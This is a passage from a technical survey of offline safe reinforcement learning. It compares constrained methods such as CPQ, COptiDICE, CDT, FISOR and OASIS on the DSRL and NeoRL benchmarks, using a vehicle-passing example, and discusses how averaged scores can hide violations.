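The bracketed term is 1 if the next action's estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise, so an unsafe continuation adds nothing to the value. The policy maximises the reward estimate multiplied by the same kind of term. Xu and colleagues tried the altered cost critic with a multiplier, but it worked poorly. They note that raising the estimates for flagged actions also raises them for similar recorded actions.

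For the vehicle, the estimated cost of the verge rises from 1 to 4.5. This is far below the true cost of 12 but above the limit, so the verge scores 0. The close pass, with an average cost of 4, also scores 0. Stopping scores 2 and the wide pass scores 6, so the vehicle takes the wide pass.

That choice depends on a single record. If the autoencoder flags the wide pass as unfamiliar, the cost of that pass also goes above the limit and the vehicle stops. Xu and colleagues observed this kind of mistake. CPQ's costs were sometimes lower than they needed to be because the detector had flagged recorded actions.

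CPQ has a worse problem when every available action exceeds the limit, as may happen to a vehicle already stuck beside the lorry. All the actions then score 0, so the scores don't distinguish the mildest violation from the most severe. A score of 0 is also pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. If the reward were minus the energy used, unsafe actions would score higher than safe ones.

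Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots with a limit on total torque. Half of the two million transitions in each dataset came from a safe policy with low rewards and half from an unsafe one with high rewards. CPQ stayed within the limit and got higher rewards than either BCQ or BEAR with a multiplier. But a torque limit, which DeepThermal's benchmark test also used, is easy to learn. Liu and colleagues found that CPQ was either too cautious or far over the limit in robot tasks with boundaries and speed limits.

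### Reweighting the records

COptiDICE, the method of Lee and colleagues, works with the frequencies of states and actions. Any policy produces some long-run distribution d over them, and its expected reward and cost are averages under d. The problem becomes

maximise (average reward under d) − α · D(d, data), subject to (average cost under d) ≤ κ

where D measures how far d is from the recorded distribution and α sets the penalty for that distance. Further constraints keep the flow into and out of each state in balance, so that some policy could actually produce d.

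This problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false optimum. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the version without costs. The derivation relies on Slater's condition, which roughly requires a solution that satisfies the inequalities with room to spare. With a cost limit, this means that some distribution must have a cost below κ. Under Slater's condition, finding the right weights on the constraints, called Lagrange multipliers, is equivalent to finding d. The multipliers are easier to find because every term in the resulting formula is an average over recorded transitions. The cost multiplier is one of them, so the method can find it in the same minimisation as the rest.

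The solution gives each record a weight w, the ratio of its frequency under the new policy to its frequency in the data. Behaviour cloning with these weights produces the policy. If the penalty for distance is negligible, the vehicle should pass closely in two thirds of approaches and wide in the rest. The average cost is then exactly 3, if the estimate of 4 for a close pass is right.

Eight records are too few to be sure of that, and Lee and colleagues found that a version using the plain estimate often broke the limit. The full method therefore uses a deliberately high estimate, found by reweighting the dataset to make the policy's cost as high as possible while keeping the reweighted data within a distance ε of the original. In the extreme case, only the four slow close passes count, and the estimated cost of a close pass rises to 6. The vehicle may then pass closely in only 40 per cent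 of approaches, which gives a true average cost of 2.2. Each recorded close pass has a weight of 0.5 and the single wide pass has a weight of 6, so more than half of the new behaviour copies one recorded event.

The policy network must also represent the two manoeuvres separately. A network that averaged their steering angles would take a course between them that nobody drove. Lee and colleagues use a network whose distribution over actions can have several peaks.

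The first COptiDICE experiment used 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1 and datasets from policies with a cost of either 0.09 (safe) or 0.11 (unsafe). Staying close to the recorded data helped when the data was safe, but it made the other methods violate the limit severely when the data was unsafe. Only the full COptiDICE generally met the limit on the unsafe data, and it gave up some reward to do so when the dataset was very small. The high cost estimate also reduced violations on simulated robots. A larger ε made the policy more cautious, but an engineer would have to choose ε before seeing the policy run.

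### Requesting a reward and a budget

CPQ and COptiDICE need the limit before training starts. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), from Liu and colleagues, takes the limit as an input, so an operator can change it after training.

CDT is a form of behaviour cloning. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads the recent states and actions together with two numbers for each step: the reward still to come and the cost still to come. In training, both numbers come from the rest of the recorded run, and the network learns to predict the recorded action. In use, the operator sets the two starting values, for instance a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. As *CORMA* (2026) describes the procedure, the system then subtracts what each step brings:

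R(t+1) = R(t) − r(t) and C(t+1) = C(t) − c(t)

An operator can easily request a combination of reward and cost that the data do not contain, and the network may then reach the requested reward but exceed the cost budget. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add relabelled copies of good runs to the training data. The algorithm makes up an impossible request, finds the recorded run with the highest reward within the requested cost, and labels a copy of that run with the request. For a reward of 9 at a cost of 1, it would copy the wide pass. This trains the network to give up reward when the two targets conflict.

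Across five robot tasks, average cost was 0.72 times the limit with this relabelling and 1.54 times the limit without it. When CDT output a single action instead of a probability distribution, average cost was 4.55 times the limit, though one task accounts for most of that. Without relabelling, asking for more reward also raised the cost until it exceeded the limit.

For a reward of 9 and a budget of 3, CDT selects the close pass because four records show a reward of 9 at a cost of only 2. The network cannot detect that this low cost depended on an empty road, and the actual average cost is 4. If the operator reduces the budget to 1, the network selects the wide pass without retraining.

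Liu and colleagues call runs of this kind "lucky". Their method filters out rare combinations of high reward and low cost and draws its copies from several runs near the best one. Neither step would help here, because four of the ten records are lucky. CDT's training also doesn't cover what happens after the vehicle exceeds its budget, when the cost still to come becomes negative.

Some later methods try to make the sequence model better account for the consequences of actions. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses learned reward and cost critics to penalise the model during training. It reports consistent gains over strong baselines on 38 tasks from DSRL, a public benchmark for offline safe learning.

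Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, blame step-by-step prediction, because small errors add up over a long run. They use a diffusion model, which generates a whole stretch of trajectory at once from random noise. The cost limit steers the model towards trajectories within the budget, and a separate reward signal favours those with higher reward. The reward signal can steer the model back towards high-cost trajectories, so during training they lower the reward of any trajectory that incurs a cost in its first few steps. Their method met the limit on 36 of the 38 tasks and had the highest reward of the safe methods on 21.

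### Ruling out violations

CPQ, COptiDICE and CDT all allow some cost, and Xu and colleagues left hard limits to future work. Zhan, who worked on DeepThermal and CPQ, later worked on them with Zheng and colleagues. Their method, FISOR, aims for no violation at any step.

Simply setting κ to zero does not work well, because a safe state has a future cost of exactly zero and a small error in the critic is enough to make it look unsafe. FISOR instead uses a signed signal h, which is negative or zero when the current state is safe and positive when it violates the limit. It then considers the worst moment of the run instead of the total:

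V_h(s) = minimum over policies of (maximum of h over all future steps)

If V_h is zero or less, the state is feasible, meaning some policy can avoid violations forever. If V_h is positive, the state is infeasible and a violation is unavoidable. A fast-moving vehicle five metres from the lorry is not yet in violation, but its state is infeasible because it cannot stop in time. Control engineers call this kind of calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis.

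FISOR learns the hazard critic Q_h by bootstrapping:

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

V_h should be the lowest hazard over all available actions, but searching them all for the minimum would favour untried actions whose hazard is underestimated. Zheng and colleagues instead fit V_h only to recorded actions, penalising overestimates more than underestimates so that V_h is pulled towards the lowest hazard values among those actions. At their setting of 0.9, an overestimate counts nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size.

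FISOR's policy again learns by imitating the recorded actions, with a weight on each. In feasible states, actions with a positive hazard get zero weight, and the others get more weight the higher their reward. In infeasible states, reward does not affect the weights, and actions get more weight the lower their hazard. The hazard critic does not depend on the policy or the reward critic, so FISOR needs no multiplier to balance reward against hazard. The policy is a diffusion model. In use, it generates 16 candidate actions, and FISOR takes the one with the lowest hazard.

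Under FISOR, the vehicle stops and waits, because even the wide pass spends one step within a metre of the lorry, and FISOR treats that as a violation just like a close pass. If the vehicle is already too close to stop, FISOR is still designed to choose the least hazardous option, whereas CPQ's scores would all be zero. But FISOR has no budget to adjust, so an operator who would accept one step inside the margin would have to redefine the violation.

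Zheng and colleagues compared seven methods on 26 DSRL tasks, and FISOR was the only one with an average cost below the limit in all of them. But the limits were 5 or 10 per run, not zero. FISOR's average cost rounded to zero in only seven tasks, and in one task, where a simulated car pushes an object, it was 8.9 against a limit of 10. FISOR is designed to meet a "hard constraint", but most of the trained policies still violated it sometimes. Some policies were also of little use. On a swimming task, FISOR was the only safe method, but its normalised return was −0.04, on a scale where strong policies score close to 1.

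In ablation tests, removing the separate objective for infeasible states raised the cost on a driving task from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit. Replacing the hazard critic with an ordinary cost critic made most policies in a second group much too cautious.

These tests do not measure a gap created by chance events. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adopts FISOR's signal and gives its values as −1 for a safe state and 25 for a violation. Training averages the hazard over the next states that followed an action. With γ close to 1, an action that leads to a violation with probability p and is otherwise safe therefore has a hazard of about 26p − 1. The action counts as safe if p is at most 1/26, or nearly 4 per cent. Even with a perfectly trained critic, a manoeuvre that ended in a collision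 once in thirty attempts would be classed as feasible.

### Budgets, rankings and gentler updates

A ban on violations makes sense for collisions but not for wear, energy use or time spent near a boundary, where some cost is acceptable. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, extend feasibility to such cases by making the remaining cost budget δ part of the state. Their critic estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after an action. The policy then maximises reward among the actions for which this cost is at most δ.

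With a budget of 3, the vehicle may stop or pass wide, so it passes wide and has 2 left for the next obstacle. With a budget of 0, it has to stop, as it does with FISOR. The permitted actions do not depend on the policy, so again there is no multiplier.

The budget can follow the rule δ′ = (δ − c)/γ in a system without randomness, but the rule fails when outcomes vary. With a budget of 4, the close pass is permitted because its average cost is 4. If traffic then appears, the vehicle will need 6 but has only 4 left, so it has no permitted action. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity in random systems. They report results that match or beat earlier methods on DSRL and on a navigation task built from ship movements in the Singapore Strait, where records are plentiful and trial and error with real ships is not an option.

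Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to put safety strictly before reward in *LexiSafe*. One phase of training lowers the cost as far as possible, and another trains the same network to raise reward. For the vehicle, the safety phase favours stopping and the reward phase then favours passing. To stop the reward phase from undoing the safety phase, Yang and colleagues penalise cost there too, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. Errors in estimated cost can therefore still affect LexiSafe. In the published single-cost algorithm, both phases run at every training step.

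The reward phase also has the same formal goal as the original problem, which is to earn the highest reward while keeping the average cost within κ and staying close to the data. With one cost, the ordering may help the search but does not change which policy is best. Ranking matters more in the version for several costs, which could put collisions before traffic rules and both before comfort. The ranking is meant to prevent a policy from trading one limit against another, as DeepThermal's single weighted sum allowed. Yang and colleagues report that their method had fewer violations and performed better on DSRL than the constrained methods they compared it with.

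FOCAL, by Keswani and colleagues, keeps FISOR's approach to feasibility but changes how the policy learns from the critics. FISOR's weights grow exponentially with an action's estimated advantage over the alternatives. At a typical scale, overestimating the advantage by 2 multiplies the weight by about seven, so a few bad estimates can dominate training. FOCAL instead nudges a copy of the recorded action in the direction that improves the reward critic's estimate in feasible states, or the hazard critic's estimate in infeasible ones. Another term keeps the copy close to the original action.

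FOCAL leaves unsafe actions in feasible states out of this training. That would remove nine of the vehicle's ten records, leaving the policy only one example from which to learn to stop. In use, FOCAL varies its actions freely when no violation seems reachable and chooses more typical ones as the hazard rises. It generates each action in one pass, which is faster than diffusion. Keswani and colleagues report that it met the cost limits on every DSRL task they tested, with competitive or higher returns.

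### What the proofs assume about the data

Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough α raises the estimated cost of every out-of-distribution action above the limit. Like the basic proof for conservative Q-learning, this one covers rare actions but not actions that nobody took, such as driving onto the verge. They also prove that the learned cost estimate ends up within the limit in recorded states, and that the reward estimate comes close to the value of the best safe policy. The cost result is about the critic's estimate, so it carries over to the real system only if that estimate is not too low.

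The bound on reward contains the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)³, which is about four million when γ is 0.99. The bound also grows as the data become sparser in the states that the new policy visits, and becomes infinite if one of those states never occurs in the data. With realistic errors in the critic, the bound gives very little information about a particular controller.

Lee and colleagues assume that every combination of state and action has a positive probability in the data, which no real dataset with valve positions or steering angles can show. Their high estimate of cost comes from CoinDICE, whose upper confidence bound on a given policy's cost is proven to hold as the dataset grows. To save computation, COptiDICE leaves out one of CoinDICE's optimisations and reuses weights it has already calculated. The tests support this shortcut, but CoinDICE's proof does not automatically cover it.

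For CDT, Liu and colleagues analyse the data but give no safety guarantee. They assume that a policy can reliably reproduce any recorded run, which excludes close passes that were safe only by luck. Like Xu's bound, the one Bai and colleagues give for policies of this type becomes loose when the requested outcome is rare in the data. Hu and colleagues analyse only systems with almost no randomness.

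Keswani and colleagues prove that errors in the critics disturb FOCAL's training less than they disturb exponential weighting. They also bound the hazard of the actions the policy learns to copy, but they measure that hazard with the learned critic. Yang and colleagues bound constraint violation and lost reward for a single cost, and use these bounds to derive how much data is needed. In practice, they assume in the reward phase that the network has preserved what it learned about safety. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a state within the budget always has at least one permitted action, provided the minimum cost is known exactly.

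Zheng and colleagues derive the exact form of FISOR's best policy, which multiplies the behaviour policy's probabilities by the weights. FISOR's policy can therefore never choose an action that the behaviour policy would not take. If the one recorded stop were missing from the vehicle's data, every remaining recorded manoeuvre would involve a violation. FISOR would then class the state as infeasible and choose a way past the lorry, even though the vehicle could have stopped.

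## DSRL: public datasets for testing constrained learners

Until 2023, researchers with a new method for offline safe learning usually had to make their own test data, as Xu and colleagues did for CPQ and Lee and colleagues did for COptiDICE. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) released DSRL, a shared collection of 38 datasets with over 75,000 recorded runs, in which every step has both a reward and a cost. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) published the journal version under the same title. FISOR and nearly all the later methods described above have been tested on DSRL.

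D4RL, the public collection on which Zhan and colleagues tested MORE, could not serve this purpose. It holds runs by random policies, half-trained agents, experts and people, with a reward at each step but no cost. A researcher can calculate some costs afterwards, such as a robot's total torque, but cannot change the runs, which were collected without a cost limit in mind. A test of safe learning needs a mix of runs, including some that earned a high reward by breaking the limit and some that did nearly as well within it.

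### How the datasets were made

The 38 tasks run in three existing simulators. Safety Gymnasium provides 21. In 16 of these, a simple robot or a car has to reach goals, press buttons, push an object or drive in a circle without entering forbidden areas. In the other five, a walking or swimming robot has to move forward within a speed limit. Bullet Safety Gym adds eight similar tasks with shorter runs and more kinds of robot, including a drone. The remaining nine are driving tasks in MetaDrive, where a vehicle incurs a cost for colliding, leaving the road or speeding.

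A run lasts at most 100 to 1,000 steps, depending on the task. The state has 7 to 261 variables, and the largest tasks have more state variables than DeepThermal's boilers. But no task has more than eight action variables, compared with 30 to 50 for a boiler.

Liu and colleagues generated the data by trial and error, which offline learning is meant to avoid but which does no harm in a simulator. They trained policies on each task with the seven online safe-learning algorithms in their companion package, FSRL, while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, and recorded the runs. Policies trained under looser limits learned to take more risks for reward. The group kept a minimum amount of randomness in the actions so that no policy settled into one routine too early. For the driving tasks, they varied the aggressiveness of a standard rule-based driver model.

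They then pooled the runs for each task and plotted each run's total reward against its total cost. In most tasks, the upper edge of the points rises to the right because a policy that accepts more cost can earn more reward. Many runs have nearly the same cost and reward, so a density filter removes some runs from crowded areas and keeps those in sparse areas. The finished dataset covers the plot widely, but the number of runs in an area no longer reflects how often any policy behaved that way.

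The upper edge does not clearly rise in the Safety Gymnasium tasks that involve goals, buttons or pushing. These tasks start from random positions, so a robot sometimes has a clear path to its goal and earns a high reward at zero cost, even under a reckless policy. As with the close pass on an empty road, the dot shows how the run turned out but is weak evidence of how risky the policy was. Liu and colleagues note that the trade-off reappears in the expert policies' training curves, which average over several runs.

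Users can apply three further filters to make the data harder to learn from. The first keeps only a fraction of the runs. The second deletes the runs in a chosen area of the plot, leaving mostly cautious or mostly reckless behaviour. The third relabels a percentage of the high-cost runs with a low cost and a high reward, which imitates lucky runs and faulty records. The filters always give the same result for the same settings, so different groups can test on identical data. A third package, OSRL, contains ready-made versions of the offline algorithms.

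### Scoring a policy

Rewards and costs have different scales in every task, so Liu and colleagues convert them:

normalised reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

normalised cost = C / κ

R and C are the policy's total reward and total cost, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task. If the recorded rewards range from 100 to 500, a policy that earns 300 scores 0.5. A policy can score below 0 or above 1 if it does worse or better than every recorded run. For cost, the line between safe and unsafe is always at 1. With a limit of 20, a policy that incurs a cost of 24 scores 1.2, meaning that it exceeded its limit by a fifth. (If the limit is zero, a small constant added to both numbers avoids a division by zero.)

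The comparison considers reward only for policies that meet the safety limit. The group tested each method at limits of 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. At each limit they used three random seeds and ran each resulting policy 20 times, so every published score is an average over 180 runs.

### Seven methods compared

The comparison covers CDT, CPQ, COptiDICE, and BCQ and BEAR with a Lagrange multiplier. It also includes two versions of behaviour cloning. One imitates all the recorded runs, and the other, BC-Safe, imitates only the runs that met the cost limit. The table gives the average normalised cost in each simulator, with the normalised reward in brackets. The last column shows the number of tasks in which a method's average cost was below the limit.

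| Method | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit, of 38 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning, all runs | 3.03 (0.46) | 3.36 (0.64) | 2.06 (0.42) | 7 |
| BC-Safe | 0.75 (0.34) | 0.82 (0.52) | 0.58 (0.18) | 31 |
| CDT | 1.06 (0.54) | 1.04 (0.68) | 0.80 (0.42) | 21 |
| BCQ with multiplier | 3.29 (0.50) | 3.11 (0.74) | 2.05 (0.54) | 8 |
| BEAR with multiplier | 2.70 (0.39) | 3.80 (0.48) | 0.39 (0.02) | 14 |
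| CPQ | 2.79 (0.27) | 1.12 (0.33) | 0.06 (−0.06) | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 2.65 (0.37) | 2.55 (0.55) | 2.77 (0.58) | 8 |

BC-Safe, which is only supervised imitation of a filtered dataset, is the one method whose average is within the limit in all three simulators. In the main table of the 2023 preprint, no method passes in all three, and BC-Safe fails in MetaDrive with an average of 1.20. That table covers only 23 selected tasks, three of them in MetaDrive, where BC-Safe scored 0.14, 0.21 and 3.25. The one bad result has less effect on the average over all nine driving tasks, which is 0.58. The preprint's appendix already contained the full results, so the journal version changed the selection of tasks and not the experiments.

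The table in the same appendix shows BC-Safe exceeding the cost limit in seven tasks, although the text describes it as staying below the limit in every task. In one of the car tasks, it incurred 3.38 times the permitted cost. It also earned less reward than CDT in all three simulators, and less than half as much in MetaDrive.

Liu and colleagues, who developed CDT, consider it the more balanced method and write that it generally earns higher rewards "while maintaining safety". The table supports the claim about rewards but not the one about safety. An engineer who ranks safety first, as the benchmark's rules require, would choose BC-Safe.

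CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the limit in one of the button tasks but almost zero in the driving tasks. Its reward in the driving tasks was lower than that of any recorded run, which suggests that the vehicle hardly moved.

Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to errors in estimated cost, which do more damage than errors in reward because cost has a fixed limit. Underestimating cost leads to a risky policy, and overestimating it leads to an overly cautious one. The results fit this explanation, since the most reliable method doesn't estimate cost. But they report no measurements of the critics' errors, so they have not tested the explanation directly.

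Chen and colleagues later found related evidence in diffusion planners that use a separate network to predict a trajectory's total cost while still generating it. On several DSRL tasks, these predictions had a low and unstable correlation with the true cost. Predicting cost from an unfinished, noisy trajectory is probably harder than a critic's usual task, so the finding supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

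The definition of a task also affects the results. Both Safety Gymnasium and Bullet Safety Gym have tasks in which a car drives in a circle, with almost identical rules. BCQ with a multiplier reached 1.89 times the limit in the Bullet version and 5.25 and 6.58 times the limit in the two Safety Gymnasium versions. CPQ met the limit in the Bullet version but not in the other two. Liu and colleagues point to the length of the runs, which is up to 300 steps in Bullet and 500 shorter steps in Safety Gymnasium. Longer runs give errors more time to build up. If that is the cause, the problem could be worse in plants that operate continuously for months.

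### Smaller, skewed and misleading datasets

When Liu and colleagues removed part of the data, most methods became less safe. BCQ with a multiplier and CPQ were especially sensitive to dataset size, whereas CDT changed little. An organisation with few records therefore has some reason to prefer CDT to CPQ, though it would still have to deal with CDT's frequent small violations.

They also skewed the data in two ways. One version deleted high-reward runs from the low-cost half of the plot, so most of the remaining high-reward runs had high costs. Policies trained on this "tempting" data took more risks in the Bullet tasks, with higher rewards and higher costs. The other version deleted high-reward runs from the high-cost half, and training on it tended to reduce the cost. The choice of records can change a policy's behaviour even when the algorithm stays the same.

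The DSRL outlier test relabelled 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the high-cost runs as low-cost and successful. CPQ then performed much worse in Safety Gymnasium, with lower reward and higher cost. A learner that relies on the recorded labels cannot identify these runs as dangerous. A broken sensor in a plant could produce the same kind of false record.

### What an average below 1 can hide

Suppose a method incurs costs of 16, 10 and 20 at limits of 40, 20 and 10. Its normalised costs are 0.4, 0.5 and 2.0, which average 0.97, so the benchmark counts it as safe even though it incurred twice the permitted cost at the strictest limit. An operator of dangerous equipment would be most likely to choose that limit, and good results at the looser limits would not reassure them.

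Averaging over tasks has the same effect. Chen and colleagues report that their diffusion method has an average cost of 0.70 over all 38 tasks, the only average below 1 in their comparison. This average includes costs of 2.74 on a circle task and 4.56 on a drone task. On the drone task, the policy also earned less reward than the worst recorded run.

Even the average score for a single task can hide severe violations in individual runs. BC-Safe passes a task in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle, with an average cost of 0.96, but the standard deviation over the 180 runs is 2.67. Since costs cannot be negative, that average and standard deviation mean at least one run must have had a cost more than eight times the limit.

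Rare failures may not appear in the tests. Each trained policy gets only 20 test runs at a given limit, and a policy with a one per cent chance of disaster per run has an 82 per cent chance of completing all 20 without one. Testing several policies helps to compare training methods, but an operator installs a single policy and needs to know how often that one fails.

This matters most for methods that aim to prevent every violation. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their DSRL results show safety on average and do not establish that every state was safe, although FOCAL uses FISOR's state-by-state signal in training. The standard DSRL scores leave out the worst run and the share of runs over the limit, although DSRL could record either just as easily because the simulator reports the cost of every step.

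The published scores also benefit from trial runs that would not be possible at a plant. Liu and colleagues chose the algorithms' settings by running trained policies in the simulator to see each method's best performance. They acknowledge that choosing settings without such runs is an unsolved problem. Brahmanage and Kumar note that one recent rival method even used the simulator during policy training, unlike the benchmark's standard methods.

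### Results in 2026

Newer methods are usually tested under stricter limits than the original seven were. Chen and colleagues used a limit of 10 in every task and reran several older methods alongside their own.

| Method | Tasks within a limit of 10, of 38 | Average normalised reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues' diffusion method | 36 | 0.33 |
| FISOR | 27 | 0.35 |
| CAPS (switches between several trained policies) | 21 | 0.35 |
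| CCAC (gives the limit to the policy and critics as an input) | 20 | 0.18 |
| CDT | 16 | 0.41 |
| TREBI (an earlier diffusion planner) | 15 | 0.28 |
| CPQ | 14 | 0.20 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 0.46 |

Compliance has clearly improved, but reward has not. COptiDICE and CDT have the highest average rewards, but they break the limit in most tasks, and much of their reward may come from breaking it.

Zheng and colleagues reported that FISOR kept average cost below the limit in all 26 tasks they tried, but in tests on all 38 tasks, its average cost exceeded the limit in 11, reaching almost 16 times the limit in one. The 12 additional tasks may account for much of the difference. Either way, the results on 26 tasks were a poor guide to the results on the full set.

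Chen and colleagues did not include BC-Safe, which met the original, looser limits in 31 tasks, so their table doesn't show how many it would meet at a limit of 10. Without that figure, progress since 2023 is hard to judge, because the new methods have to beat simple filtered imitation as well as CPQ and COptiDICE.

Imitation remains competitive. *DexDICE* (2026) trains without rewards or costs, using only ten runs marked as successful, ten marked as safe, and the whole unlabelled dataset. On a revised version of DSRL, its average cost was below the limit in all three groups of tasks, but it exceeded the limit in seven of the 38 individual tasks.

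*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) presents a method that tries to certify the selected data before training, and compares it with BC-Safe, among others. On 15 DSRL tasks, the method issues a certificate when it can and otherwise returns a cautious selection explicitly marked as uncertified. This label warns engineers of a problem they would otherwise discover only when the policy runs. But "within budget" in these experiments still refers to average cost.

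Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even when the papers use the same DSRL data. Keswani and colleagues set cost limits of 10 in Safety Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. *GAS* (2026) sets its limits at 10 to 90 per cent of the maximum cost in each task. Brahmanage and Kumar give a formula for normalised cost that subtracts the minimum cost and divides by the range. The formula does not use the limit, although they cite DSRL as its source.

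In a task with costs from 0 to 100, a policy with a cost of 24 scores 1.2 under the DSRL formula at a limit of 20. In *GAS* it would score 2.4 under the strictest limit and about 0.27 under the loosest. The formula printed by Brahmanage and Kumar gives 0.24. The policy's behavior is identical throughout, so a reader needs to know the limit and the formula before comparing two published scores.

### Data closer to a plant's records

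DSRL's wide coverage makes it a good test of how algorithms handle a trade-off, but few plants have such data, because no operator would deliberately run a reactor at a dozen levels of risk to collect it. Plant logs contain hardly any of the runs that break safety limits, which a DSRL learner can use to learn what to avoid, so a cost critic would probably do worse on them. Plain cloning might do better than it does on DSRL, since it would copy people who mostly respect the limits. The ranking of methods on DSRL may therefore not carry over to a plant. Liu and colleagues warn against overfitting to their three simulators and call for real-world data.

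Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021), at Nanjing University and the company Polixir, had already raised the problem of unrealistic data for ordinary offline learning. Their paper, *NeoRL*, describes a "reality gap" between existing benchmarks and the systems on which they wanted to use offline learning. Real records are narrow and often few, the systems behave unpredictably, and someone has to check a policy before it runs. Their benchmark includes simulated industrial equipment, energy storage in buildings and share trading, as well as the usual walking robots.

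To imitate cautious operation, the group trained policies online and saved versions that earned about 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the best policy's return. These versions collected the data, taking their standard action without added randomness four times out of five. The industrial task is already unpredictable, so the group added no randomness there. Each task also has a separate test dataset, collected by a different policy, for judging the trained policies before they run.

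The conference version, by Qin, Zhang and colleagues, gives an example of how slowly records can build up. If a city's power network records one decision every five minutes and each run lasts a week, a year yields only about 52 runs, or about 105,000 steps. The DSRL dataset for one simple navigation task contains 2,022 runs of up to 1,000 steps, and collecting that many steps on the power network would take almost 20 years. Faster sampling yields more records, as it did for DeepThermal, but adds little variety.

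In NeoRL, Qin and colleagues also set a more realistic standard for success by comparing each learned policy with the working controller, run without the random actions added during data collection. Benchmarks commonly compare a learned policy with the average return in the dataset, which those random actions lower. If a working controller scores 100 in normal use and 90 while it experiments, a learned policy that scores 95 beats the data but would perform worse than the controller it replaces.

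Against this standard, many offline methods did not significantly outperform the controller that produced the data. Qin and colleagues also found that plain behaviour cloning beat these methods in nearly half of the tasks. The policies were chosen by running them in the simulator, so poor selection cannot explain these results. When the group had to choose policies from recorded data alone, the available off-policy evaluation methods were hardly better than choosing at random. An operator with only recorded data would not know which trained policy to install, even if one was an improvement.

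The original NeoRL has no cost limits, so it cannot be used to test whether methods such as CPQ or CDT would stay safe on narrow data. *NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) adds some of the missing difficulties in seven new simulated tasks. The data come from extremely conservative control, actions take effect after a delay, and outside influences disturb the system. The tasks also include global safety constraints that a controller cannot easily check while choosing an action. A cap on a plant's total emissions over a shift would be one such constraint, since no single valve movement breaks it. Gao and colleagues report that current methods still "often struggle to outperform" the policy that collected the data.

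More recent results are better but not conclusive. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports the best score on four of the seven NeoRL-2 datasets and the highest total. The constraint in its title keeps the policy close to the data and is not a safety limit. The strongest earlier method was TD3+BC, which only adds a cloning term to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Beating other learners is also a less demanding test than beating the controller already in service.

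Many researchers also avoid the parts of these benchmarks that most resemble an industrial plant. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) follows earlier studies in using only NeoRL's three walking and running robots, with 1,000 runs for each dataset. It leaves out the simulated industrial equipment, which NeoRL's designers included to represent turbines and chemical reactors.

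## Repairing the dataset: OASIS and defences against corrupted data

The methods described so far change how the learner is trained. Some researchers change the data instead. They expect many logs to contain productive but unsafe runs and safe but unproductive ones, with very few that are both productive and safe.

*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safe dataset mismatch". A dataset is "tempting" if it comes from policies that earn more reward than the best policy within the cost limit, which is possible only by breaking the limit. A "conservative" dataset comes from policies with both less reward and less cost than that best policy. Because offline learners stay close to the recorded behaviour, they tend to break the limit when trained on tempting data and earn little reward when trained on conservative data.

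The simplest repair is to show the learner the good runs more often. Yao and colleagues gave each run a weight based on its total reward and cost. This worked when the dataset covered the full range of behaviour, but it failed on a tempting dataset, which had too few good runs to emphasise. They therefore generated more good runs.

### How OASIS makes new records

OASIS first trains a diffusion model on short stretches of the log, each labelled with its total reward and total cost. During training, the algorithm hides the label for a random share of the stretches, so the model learns to work both with and without a request. To generate a stretch, it starts from a recorded state followed by random noise, and removes the noise in K steps. At each step it combines two estimates of the noise:

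estimate = (estimate without request) + w · (estimate with request − estimate without request)

The weight w controls how strongly the requested reward and cost steer the result. Yao and colleagues use three requested costs, all within the limit.

The result contains only states. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, infers the action that would lead from each state to the next, and two more networks estimate the reward and cost of each step. All three learn from the original log. An ordinary offline learner, BCQ with a Lagrange multiplier, then trains only on the generated records.

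### Results on six robot tasks

Yao and colleagues tested OASIS on six tasks from Bullet Safety Gym, in which a ball, car or drone runs in a straight line or follows a circle. They used tempting datasets and a cost limit of 20. The table gives the average cost as a multiple of the limit, with the reward in brackets as a fraction of the highest in the dataset. The first three columns use the same learner on different data. The second column uses records from a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), an older type of generator given the same requests as OASIS.

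| Task | Original log | CVAE data | OASIS data | FISOR, original log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball, run | 1.96 (0.51) | 1.40 (0.25) | 0.79 (0.28) | 0.04 (0.17) |
| Car, run | 2.31 (0.96) | 0.00 (0.88) | 0.02 (0.85) | 0.15 (0.85) |
| Drone, run | 5.19 (0.76) | 2.80 (0.21) | 0.79 (0.13) | 2.52 (0.44) |
| Ball, circle | 2.62 (0.76) | 1.39 (0.49) | 0.45 (0.70) | 0.00 (0.28) |
| Car, circle | 3.25 (0.79) | 1.77 (0.60) | 0.89 (0.76) | 0.15 (0.24) |
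| Drone, circle | 3.90 (0.88) | 3.31 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.60) | 0.02 (0.49) |

Of the nine methods, only OASIS kept its average cost within the limit on all six tasks. The car-circle result is the most impressive, because the same learner kept nearly all its reward while its cost fell from more than three times the limit to just below it. The CVAE results show that generating data is not enough by itself. That generator produced nearly the same trajectories whatever target it was given.

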